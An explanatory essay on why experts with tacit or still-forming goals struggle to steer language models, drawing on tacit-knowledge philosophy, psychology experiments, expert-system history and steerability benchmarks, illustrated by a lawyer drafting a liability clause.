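# Why experts with precise tacit goals struggle to steer language models

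## What steering toward an unstated goal involves

Steering a language model means guiding it toward a particular result with prompts, examples and corrections, as when a user asks a chatbot for a text and then asks for changes. This tends to go well when any good text will do. It is harder when the user has a tacit goal, meaning that she can tell on sight whether a result is right but has not fully stated what she wants, and perhaps cannot. Experts often have such goals.

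Suppose a lawyer for a group of clinics buying scheduling software asks a model to draft a limitation-of-liability clause, which limits what the vendor owes if things go wrong. The model produces a competent draft that caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, excludes claims for indirect damages, and makes exceptions for fraud and a few other matters. She immediately rejects it as wrong for this client and this vendor. She asks for something more protective of the customer, and the model removes the cap. She asks for something less aggressive, and it restores the cap, softens the wording throughout, and drops the exception for fraud. She then asks for a shorter clause that deals with patient data, and it adds a separate, higher cap for data breaches but makes the clause protect both parties equally. After three rounds, the clause has changed a lot but is no closer to what she wants.

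Many different clauses would have satisfied her first request. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability?* (2022) compared 880 vendors' standard forms, 117 customers' forms and 289 negotiated agreements, all for low-risk IT deals under US law. Almost 97% of the vendors' forms capped the vendor's liability, while almost 53% of the customers' forms left it unlimited. Negotiated agreements nearly always had a cap, but only 39% set it at twelve months' fees, and roughly 30% set it at a higher defined amount. These differences matter to the people who sign, and limitation of liability was the most negotiated term in World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024), a survey of 937 organisations.

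### Unsaid, hard to word, still forming

The lawyer simply had not mentioned some of what she wanted. She acts for the customer, and the software will hold patient records, so a breach could cost her client far more than a year's fees. If the model had asked, she would have explained this in a sentence.

Part of her goal is hard to put into words. The clinics have few other vendors, and this one's in-house counsel resists when he feels pushed, so the clause has to look like something he would sign without calling a meeting. She can tell at a glance that the first draft doesn't, but she can't identify the words at fault. Her best attempt at a description was "less aggressive", which also fits hundreds of clauses she would reject. Writers have the same problem. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) discuss a passage in the manner of the novelist Marilynne Robinson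 and argue that nobody could specify its syntax in a prompt, because such choices "emerge from compositional judgment exercised sentence by sentence".

The rest of her goal was still forming. Until the fourth draft included a separate cap for data breaches, she had no view on whether they should be uncapped or have a higher cap of their own. Now she thinks the vendor might accept a separate cap. The fourth draft was no closer to her goal partly because her goal had changed. Goals may also form this way in real negotiations. Legal Evolution found secondary caps in over 32% of negotiated agreements but in less than 1% of customers' own forms.

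The boundaries between these parts are blurry. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes "background desiderata", which are implicit standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out her goals. Its example is a programmer who doesn't want the model to switch to a different coding language. He would probably answer immediately if asked about that directly, but he would never think to list it himself. Whether a preference counts as unsaid or as hard to put into words therefore depends partly on what the user is asked.

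The distinction still matters because a remedy for one part may not help with another. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that helps users formulate a task and asks them questions along the way. Its designers concede that these aids assume users know their goals. When a goal is still forming, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the system produce rough drafts early so that users can discover what the outcome should be.

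### What a model can produce and what a user can get

The model could probably have written the right clause, since every feature the lawyer wanted occurs in ordinary contracts and the model wrote the wrong clause fluently. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between producibility and steerability. Producibility is the range and quality of what a model can output, whoever is guiding it. Steerability is how well a person with a specific goal can get the model to produce an output that meets it. The steerability gap is the difference in value between the best output the model could have produced for the lawyer's goal and the one she obtained.

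How well users can steer a model is separate from what the model can produce. A model that could output only one clause would be perfectly steerable, because every user would get the best clause it could produce, but it would be nearly useless. A model that could output every clause any lawyer might want could still give each of them a bad one if they couldn't steer it well.

Most benchmarks measure only producibility. The people who write a test question decide what counts as a good answer and put the necessary information into the prompt, so a high score shows what the model can do once someone has stated the goal. It is little evidence of what happens when users have to state the goal themselves.

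In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. Given the full text of the scenarios, the three models in the study named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group that relied mostly on internet search or its own knowledge did better than they did. The models' scores on matching medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. These figures don't transfer to a lawyer drafting a clause, because the participants were lay users, newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used, and a clause doesn't have a right answer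 in the same sense as the scenarios did. But the study does show that testing a model without users can miss a large failure.

### One round of steering

In each round of steering, the expert turns a goal into a prompt, the model produces an output, and the expert judges that output and uses the judgement to write a correction, which starts the next round. Information can get lost at every step.

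Some information about the goal is first lost when the user writes the prompt. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a lossy compression of what the user intends. Many different intentions produce the same few words, so nobody can tell from the words which one the user had. According to *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), the user has to know what the model can do, how to phrase the request, and what to expect from the output and how to evaluate it. In the medical study, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information.

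A model can overlook an instruction or fill a gap in a way the user would not have chosen. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the medical conversations, depending on the model, compared with more than 90% when the same models had the whole scenario. The rate dropped partly because users left things out and partly because of the models themselves. Two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

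The user then has to judge the output, and the medical participants lost much more at this step. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of their conversations but appeared in only about a third of their final answers. An expert should lose much less here; the lawyer, for example, knew within seconds that the draft was wrong.

She struggles with the next step, turning that judgement into a correction. She had weighed the cap, the tone, the vendor's history and her client's exposure together, but she gave the model only two words. The spreadsheet researchers ran into the same problem. Earlier tools had helped people decide what to change, and the researchers concluded that tools should next help people decide how to say it.

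The correction also arrives in a conversation that already contains the rejected draft. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports simulations with 15 models in which performance fell by 39% on average when instructions came over several turns instead of all at once. The models made assumptions early, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on it. Liu and colleagues object that the simulated users were passive and let wrong assumptions stand, which a real lawyer would not do. But they also note that models often treat a fragment of a follow-up message as approval of what came before. Any revision can also have side effects, which are changes to the output that the user did not ask for. For example, the lawyer's clause lost its exception for fraud when she had asked only for a gentler tone.

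### Defaults

The model has to decide anything the prompt leaves open. When it drafts a clause, for example, it must either include a cap or omit one. Such a choice is a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer has given no preference, and adds that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

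A request is underspecified when several different outputs would satisfy it and the user wants only some of them. Almost every request is underspecified to some degree. Even a short clause involves dozens of decisions about amounts, exceptions, definitions, word order and tone, and a prompt that specified all of them would be the finished clause. Adding as many instructions as possible doesn't help either. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that performance could fall by 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt.

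Models often guess unstated requirements correctly. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of each prompt and checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. That rate was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and much lower for conditional requirements (22.9%), which apply only in certain circumstances. Most of what the lawyer left out was conditional, such as terms that apply only if the client holds patient records or if she is negotiating with a particular vendor, so the model was less likely to guess it. The model's opening guess of twelve months' fees was the most common outcome in the negotiated agreements, which made it a sensible default in general but not right for her deal.

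A human colleague has defaults too, and usually better-informed ones. Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals to write up the same project once for a colleague and once for an AI system. For the colleague, they gave the general intent and left out whatever an expert in the job would know or could find out. For the AI, they wrote long step-by-step instructions because they did not trust it to infer what they meant. The participants never ran these instructions, so the study is evidence of what people expect from AI but doesn't test whether they are right. It does help explain the lawyer's first prompt, which might have been enough for an associate who had met the vendor's counsel.

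### Why the expert sees the miss

A clinic manager with no legal training might have signed the first draft, so the same text written for the same request can satisfy one user but not another.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured this most clearly, in fiction. They had 28 trained writers and three models write short passages in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, and judges compared the passages without knowing which were human. The models had a good deal of guidance. For example, the prompt for the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh contained twenty excerpts and a description of her style. Expert judges thought the human passage was better written in 82.7% of comparisons, and lay judges in 44.0%. Lay judges cited flow and clarity as reasons for their choices, while experts cited narrative voice, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also identifies a group of mostly lay readers who prioritize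 rich language and ease of reading.

The experts agreed with one another about writing quality far more than general readers did, which suggests their objections were not mere fussiness. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts reached 0.41 and general readers 0.08. The experts were also objecting to something in the text that could be fixed. After the researchers further trained a model on each author's complete works, expert judges preferred the AI passage 62% of the time.

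### Three views of the difficulty

There are three broad views on whether and why someone like the lawyer struggles to steer a model. The first is that she cannot fully state her goal because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, people know more than they can tell. The second is that the model departs from what she does state. The third is that expertise is no disadvantage and should make steering easier, because a lawyer can ask for a secondary cap by name and see exactly where a draft fails.

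The accounts differ on whether experts do worse than other people or only ask for more. The manager was content after one draft and the lawyer was unhappy after four, yet any of her four might be better than his. Counting satisfied users can't settle this, so a fair comparison would give both the same target.

The studies also differ on whether the loss occurs when users state what they want or when the model responds. The medical results suggest that it occurs when users state the problem and judge the answers, because the models did well when given the whole scenario. Yang and colleagues found that performance dropped with long lists of requirements, which suggests that the loss occurs in the model's response.

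If experts struggle to state their goals, watching them work may recover more of those goals than asking them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) found that knowledge models extracted from experts' behaviour improved decisions more than knowledge the experts put into words. But learning from examples can take a lot of text. Prompts with twenty excerpts did not produce writing that satisfied the trained writers. Further training did, using on average 583 times as much text as the prompts.

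Liu and colleagues argue that scale alone cannot solve the problem, because a larger model only gets better at predicting what the average user wants. That seems right for facts that appear nowhere in the conversation, though a stronger model might ask for them or find them in the client's earlier contracts. It might also learn what this lawyer means by "aggressive". But it cannot retrieve a preference about data breaches that she has not formed yet. At most, it can show her drafts that help her form one.

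## First view: the expert cannot fully state the goal

On the first view, the lawyer judges drafts against a standard that she can use but can't write down, so any prompt she writes leaves out part of what she wants. A better model would still have to guess the missing part, though it might guess right more often.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The slogan for this view, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from this claim. His example is that people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually can't explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an essay on later uses of the idea, points out that this could mean such knowledge can never be put into words, or only that it can't all be put into words at one time. In the second case, someone writing a prompt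 could state her whole goal with enough patience.

Polanyi (1962) had already proposed a mechanism in *Tacit Knowing*. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole and relies on details such as the set of the eyes. She can report what she attends to but may have little idea which details she relies on. Attending to the details doesn't simply solve this, because they then stop working as clues. For example, a person who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound loses track of what it means, and a player who looks at the bat misses the ball.

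Polanyi's most useful example for steering is how British police at the time helped witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features. Witnesses chose the eyes, lips and chin that came closest, but the composite was only one clue among others. A witness who failed to recognise a suspect's photograph might still pick him out at an identity parade. Polanyi adds that any description of a person usually fits millions of other people. The lawyer's "less aggressive" failed for the same reason, and a larger choice of adjectives might not have helped.

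Polanyi also considers the objection that people teach skills, so they must be able to tell what they know. He answers that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the teacher left out. By the same reasoning, no prompt is complete, but a prompt can still succeed if the reader is good enough at filling in what is missing. He also accepts that analysis can reduce the tacit part. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, though the learner then has to put them back together.

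The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, complains that Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it needs to be. He separates three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Science could in principle spell it out, even if riders can't.
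- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and its shared sense of what is acceptable. Collins sees no way to make it explicit with anything now known.

He stresses that the three usually occur together. For instance, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

Knowledge of the patient records in the lawyer's case is clearly relational. Her sense of how demanding a clause can be before the vendor's counsel takes offence looks closer to collective knowledge, since it depends on what lawyers in that market treat as normal. Her task involves little bodily skill. Collins's scheme leaves some room for optimism even about collective knowledge, because it concerns what people can spell out, and a model might learn a profession's habits from its documents without anyone spelling them out.

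Collins arrived at these distinctions by studying British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had talked to someone with a working laser. For example, the length of a particular lead mattered, and scientists got it right by copying existing designs without knowing that it mattered. Collins later decided that much of the knowledge passed between the laboratories was relational, but such knowledge looks and feels just like the other kinds until somebody states it. If he is right, an expert's sense that something can't be put into words is weak evidence that it can't.

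Lynch (2013) dwells on these relational cases in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* because they show how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit is. A secret is tacit only to people who don't know it. Similarly, the lawyer may have explained the patient records to a colleague that morning but never mentioned them to the model.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a different objection to the laser story, that it is odd to speak of tacit knowledge when nobody involved seems to have known anything about the lead. The short leads came from copying, not from any sensitivity to their length. The objection applies less to the lawyer, because she does react when a clause is wrong. But it suggests a test for any claim to a tacit goal, which is whether the expert accepts and rejects work in a consistent pattern. Some experts may fail this test. Designers often agree only weakly when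 they rank the same work, and software maintainers sometimes reject patches that their own projects once merged.

### What people can report about their own judgements

Polanyi argued mostly from examples, but psychologists have run experiments on the same point. The best known are in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another, students memorised word pairs before answering apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and they explained that it was the best-known brand or the one their mother used. Such word pairs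 doubled the share of answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. The paper concludes that people who explain their judgements often have no access to the cause and offer a plausible theory instead.

Critics have narrowed that conclusion. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people tend to guess when asked afterwards why they did something, but can report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they think aloud during the task. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned the stockings result. Shoppers may have worked along the row, comparing each pair with the one before. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and it would have been reasonable for them to deny its influence.

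The lawyer doesn't need to know why she rejected a draft, only what would satisfy her. But when she asks for a "less aggressive" version, she is guessing at the reason. If the real cause was one phrase in the second line, the model will soften everything else and may leave that phrase alone.

Explaining a preference may even change it. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed their reasons. Because the participants were students rather than jam experts, the study is weaker evidence about how analysis affects practised preferences than untrained ones.

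A related effect is verbal overshadowing, in which describing something makes a person worse at recognising it later. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. When both groups tried to pick him out of eight photographs, 38% of the describers succeeded, against 64% of the others.

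The effect replicated, but its size depended heavily on timing. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated two sets of replications in a *Registered Replication Report*. In 31 laboratories, participants described the robber soon after the video and saw the photographs later, and describing him lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. In 22 laboratories, participants described him 20 minutes after the video and saw the photographs soon afterwards, and describing him lowered accuracy by 16 points.

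The results with witnesses are weak evidence that writing a long prompt damages an expert's goal, because the witnesses could no longer see the face, whereas the lawyer has the draft in front of her. The effect also depends on expertise. *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) found that describing a wine hurt later recognition among regular drinkers without formal training, but not among trained experts or people who rarely drank wine. One reading is that describing a wine does harm when people can taste differences they lack the words for. Lawyers have a large professional vocabulary for caps and exceptions and a much poorer one for tone, so the lawyer might resemble the trained experts when she describes a clause's caps and exceptions, and the untrained regular drinkers when she describes its tone.

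### The expert-system interviews

The builders of expert systems met this obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs imitated a specialist's decisions, usually with a long list of if-then rules that engineers drew from interviews with the specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) called acquiring specialists' knowledge the critical bottleneck in the field. *A Guide to Expert Systems* (Waterman, 1986) described a paradox in which the more competent specialists become, the less able they are to describe the knowledge they use.

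*Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) measured how much is lost when an expert puts knowledge into words. It compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One came from a plant pathologist who explained how he diagnosed them, and the other from a program that derived its rules from diagnosed cases. On new cases, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first 71.8% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the program's rules. The study covered only one specialist and one crop, and diagnosing a disease has a definite right answer, unlike writing a good clause. But the result is consistent with the recent finding that models of expert behaviour improved decisions more than experts' stated knowledge did.

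Interviews could also work well. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, got its rules largely from discussions with specialists. Yu and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, asked eight outside specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without telling them who had proposed each one. The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best of the Stanford faculty. MYCIN's builders had worked through real cases and let specialists correct wrong conclusions, which is different from asking them to state their principles. The difficulty may therefore lie partly in the kind of question, since people who struggle to say what they know in general can often say a lot about a specific mistake.

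### Programs and specifications

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) makes a version of this argument about programming. It holds that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which Naur called a theory, and that the code and documentation are secondary. His chief example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a related language. The second group had the complete code, full documentation and advice from the first group. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler's structure and added patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group spotted this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing structure.

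Naur traced the original programmers' advantage to an ability to see that a new demand resembled something the program already handled. He thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to criteria, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine, which is Polanyi's point again. He also claimed that nobody can truly revive a program from its documents once the team that holds its theory has gone. That seems too strong, since programmers do take over orphaned code, often painfully. We also can't tell from a couple of cases how much of the team's theory better documentation would have captured. Still, his account explains how a model could read an entire codebase and produce a working change, only for the person who wrote the code to see immediately that it was done the wrong way.

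A shorter argument appears in a 2016 CommitStrip cartoon. A manager looks forward to the day when programs will write themselves from a comprehensive and precise specification, and a programmer replies that such a specification is already called code. The reasoning is that a program settles every detail of its own behaviour, so any text that settles the same details must contain the same decisions. Writing that text in English still requires someone to make those decisions, and English is a poor notation for the job.

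This argument is limited because a specification only has to settle the choices that somebody cares about. "Return the same items in ascending order" takes one line, and dozens of sorting programs satisfy it with differences that most users would never notice. The model's defaults can settle the remaining choices, but how many remain depends on what the person asking cares about. The clinic manager would have been happy with any competent cap on liability, so a sentence was enough for him. The lawyer cares about far more of the choices, so her prompt has to come much closer to being the clause itself.

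### Goals that form in the work

The argument so far rests on the assumption that experts already have a goal and lack only the words for it. In a second version of this view, experts often decide what they want by making things and looking at them.

The classic source for this view is *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) by Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. In his main example, an architecture teacher called Quist reviews a student's plan for a school on an awkward slope. Quist sketches as he talks, imposes a geometry on the site, and looks at what follows. A gallery that the student had treated as a passage becomes one of the building's main features. Schön called this process a conversation with the situation. The designer makes a move, sees consequences in the drawing that he didn't intend, and revises his aim. Interviewing the student at the start could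 not have revealed the gallery's eventual role.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DesignerlyLoop* that language models fit badly with design work when a designer can't fully state the goal, because a model typically treats each message as a complete specification. They interviewed eight designers and watched three of them develop a concept with GPT-4. The three spent 40% to 60% of their sessions asking follow-up questions to work out how the model had reached its suggestions. When the model's direction diverged from theirs, they couldn't tell which step was responsible, so they had to accept or reject its whole output.

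The same thing happens to people who only have to judge outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes nine practitioners grading a model's outputs in order to build automatic checks. Reading the outputs changed their criteria. They added new ones when they met kinds of error they hadn't imagined, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model tended to do. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and doubted that anyone could settle such criteria fully before seeing outputs. Their finding concerns the graders rather than the 2024 models, which are long out of date.

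In *Vibe to Code*, Sato (2026) asked five interface designers with 11 to 20 years' experience to create the top section of a web page with an AI tool. They had 30 minutes and thought aloud, then gave a short interview. One, whose goal was still forming, asked for something modern, got a page that felt too rigid, and then wondered what "modern" had meant. Another, who wanted a warmer page, said, "I have a specific image in my head but can't put it into words". This designer asked the tool for three variations, picked one that was close, and refined it.

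A third designer kept adding detail, down to the corner radius of the buttons and the exact colour of the header. The tool largely followed these specifications, but the page still looked wrong and the designer gave up. Sato suspects a more basic mismatch, because the designer expected a landing page to be full of content and the tool kept producing sparse ones. The designer hadn't stated this preference, but a single question might have brought it out. The designer also had the least experience with AI tools of the five, which could explain the failure just as well.

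Across the sessions, designers questioned their own wording in 7 of the 10 rounds where the page had the wrong tone but an acceptable layout, and in 1 of the 6 rounds where only the layout was wrong. These numbers are tiny and come from Japanese-speaking users of one tool. The paper also prints different prompts for the same round in different places, so its quotations work better as illustrations than as an exact record.

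The professionals who briefed both a colleague and an AI system told Petridis and colleagues that their written briefs felt complete, yet one remarked that people often start a project without a clear picture of what they want. Another said that a good colleague's job is to "reverse engineer the unspoken and probably unexplored" requirements. Unexplored requirements are a different problem from unspoken ones. A writer can feel that her brief is complete because she hasn't yet met the case that would show her what it lacks.

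### How much is only unsaid

The briefing study also provides some of the better evidence against the first view, or at least against its stronger versions. Participants had 20 minutes for each brief, and half of the design changed only the reader, who was either a colleague or an AI. They wrote an average of 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI. The extra text included the format of the output, which sources to use, and when to stop and check in. Participants could state all of this, since they wrote it down as soon as they stopped expecting the reader to know it.

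One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would pick something simpler. He could state this preference and the reason for it in an interview, even though such a choice can look like tacit engineering judgement.

People can also learn to write down their requirements. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 people who had little experience of prompting. In each test, participants saw a simple working game or sample conversations with a chatbot, and had to write a prompt that would reproduce the application. Half then spent 40 minutes practising with a tutor that pointed out requirements they had missed or got wrong. The other half watched a standard tutorial on prompt engineering and practised with ChatGPT.

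Scores combined how many requirements the prompt stated correctly with how many of the desired features the model then produced. The group with requirement training rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group gained 0.7 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from people leaving out fewer requirements (3.2 each, down from 5.6). Incorrect or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7 per person. Prompts that missed more requirements also tended to produce worse output (a correlation of −0.49), whereas the number of inaccurate requirements had almost no correlation with output quality (0.05).

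Software could recover only some of the omissions. Ma and colleagues ran the prompts through a tool that rewrites prompts automatically, and it added some missing requirements, such as a message for a tied game. But it never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells, in any of the 51 prompts where it could have. With the tool's help, the control group's gain reached 7.3 points, well short of the trained group's 19.1. When the researchers switched from GPT-4o to the stronger o3-mini, the trained group's gain grew to 23 points and the control group's to only 2. People who give better instructions benefit more from a model that follows instructions better. Both models are old now, and newer ones may fill in more missing requirements, but a request for a standard game doesn't indicate that someone wants the winning cells crossed out.

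The trial is strong evidence that people could state much of what they leave out. It provides little evidence about the rest, because the goal was on the screen the whole time and the researchers had chosen tasks with a definite list of requirements. The participants were also novices, and in pilot tests people skilled at prompting scored full marks on the same tasks. Even so, the trained group missed more than half the available score, and its best performer reached 63%. If people omit this much while looking at the goal, some failures that experts attribute to taste they can't put into words are probably ordinary omissions.

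### What the view predicts

If the first view is right, clarifying questions should help with facts the expert could have stated but didn't, and do little for qualities she can only recognise. The lawyer can say whether the software will hold patient records, and her answer improves the clause. But if the model asks how aggressive the clause should be, she lacks the words to answer. Trials of clarifying questions can test this prediction if they separate these facts from these qualities.

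When part of the goal is hard to put into words, showing the expert several versions should work better than asking her to describe it, because she only has to pick one. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in market research. It finds no AI remedy for needs that consumers can't articulate, and recommends watching how they work around the products they have. But it suggests that experienced managers can use AI outputs as probes, because they react to a design before they can analyse it. That reaction can bring up intuitions they had never thought to put into words.

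An early question could even do harm if the goal is still forming. If the lawyer has to say in the first round whether data breaches should be uncapped, she will probably give an answer, much as the shoppers gave reasons for choosing between identical stockings. The model's later drafts may then stick to a preference she made up on the spot. A rough draft containing a separate cap gives her something to react to, and she can easily discard it.

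The view also implies that where the lawyer's goal is settled, her verdicts on drafts should be more consistent than the reasons she gives for them. If she rejects a clause on Monday and accepts the same clause for the same deal on Thursday, she may never have had a precise goal to convey.

Finally, the trouble should largely disappear once someone has written down the whole goal. If a model is given every requirement and still produces the wrong clause, the cause can't be the lawyer's difficulty in stating the goal.

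## Second view: the model departs from what it is told

On the second view, the main problem is how the model handles the lawyer's instructions. She asked for a gentler tone, and the model removed the clause's exception for fraud. She had never told it to keep the exception, but few people would think they had to. If models often miss goals that people state plainly, then some of the failures experts attribute to taste are ordinary errors.

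### A request as a movement

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, built a test in which the prompt states the goal and a program checks the result. They asked models to rewrite texts and used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Each property is an axis on which 0 and 1 mark very low and very high values in a pool of about 8,300 news articles, Reddit posts, book excerpts and television recaps. Every text is then a point on these four axes, and a request is a move from the source text's point to a target point.

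Call the source s, the target t and the output o. The steering error is the straight-line distance between target and output, ‖t − o‖. It has two parts, one along the line from s to t and one at right angles to it. If u is the direction of the request, (t − s) / ‖t − s‖, the formulas are:

- miscalibration = |(t − o) · u| / ‖t − s‖
- side-effect share = ‖(t − o) − [(t − o) · u] u‖ / ‖o − s‖

Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots, as a fraction of the change the user asked for. The side-effect share, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the sideways error as a fraction of the change the model made.

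In an example that considers only reading difficulty and length, the source text is at (0.3, 0.4) on the study's scales, or about 650 words at an American sixth-grade level. The user wants a tenth-grade level at the same length, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a ninth-grade text of about 1,080 words, at (0.6, 0.7).

The output is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.3, or 430 words, too long, so the error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. The user asked for difficulty to change by 0.4 and it changed by 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The model moved the text by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, in total. The user didn't ask for the 0.3 change in length, so the side-effect share is 0.3 / 0.42, or 0.71.

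### How far models missed

The main test had 2,048 goals, 32 for each of 64 texts. Each prompt asked for changes to three of the four properties, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini, several of Meta's Llama 3 models, two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and three Qwen3 models from Alibaba. The newest models date from spring 2025.

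The median error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, the best large open model, and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for picking a random level for each property. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the small Llama-3.1 to 0.455 for the large one. But the side-effect share barely fell with size, and even Llama-3.3-70B, the best of its family, had a median share of 0.718.

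When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for more difficult text and didn't mention formality, the text usually became more formal too. The model's error was 0.404 when a request pushed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it pushed them in opposite directions. Experts may fairly often ask for combinations of properties that don't usually go together. The lawyer, for instance, wants a firm clause that reads as friendly, which firm legal drafting usually doesn't.

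Chang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was rewording the prompt, which helped only with the size of the change. On the small Llama-3.1, adding concrete editing advice and dropping the warning "You MUST not change anything else" reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed severe under every wording, with or without the warning.

The next remedy was best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one closest to the target. With only four versions, the small Llama had a lower error than GPT-4.1's single attempt (0.404 against 0.429). Each further doubling, up to 128 versions, lowered the error by at most 0.031. So the small model could produce better rewrites than it usually did, which is a small example of the steerability gap. The program could choose the best version because it had the exact target. An expert who knows the right clause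 when she sees it could choose by eye, but she would have to read as many as 128 drafts.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, did best. Chang and colleagues tried it only on the small Llama, with two properties and one requested change at a time. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 that the untrained model reached with 128 attempts. The side-effect share did not fall (0.147 before, 0.160 after). But the untrained model's share is artificially low, because it copied the source word for word in 13.2% of cases, and a copy can't have side effects.

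The trained model's rewrites still had problems. For example, one prompt asked for a much more informal version of a celebrity news story. The model added phrases like "all like super angry", and the formality score dropped sharply. But the chatty filler also made the sentences longer, which raised the reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6.

### Are the goals too artificial?

People don't ask a chatbot to move a text by 0.4 on a readability scale, and "slightly" means different things to different people. Chang and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. In scoring, they sorted targets and outputs into the bands that the wording implied, with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.5, so the model didn't have to match an exact number that wasn't in the prompt. They accept that some miscalibration remains because the model isn't given the cut-offs. They also made sure each request was feasible, so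 no prompt asked for an extremely informal text to become even more informal. And they found real users in public chat logs asking for changes in reading level, formality, length and repetitiveness.

The formulas are a weaker part of the evidence. The one for reading difficulty, for example, uses only words per sentence and syllables per word. Chang and colleagues asked a language model which of two versions was harder to read, more formal and so on, and it agreed with the formulas in 67% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the property. That is well above chance, but some rewrites that failed the formula might still have satisfied a person.

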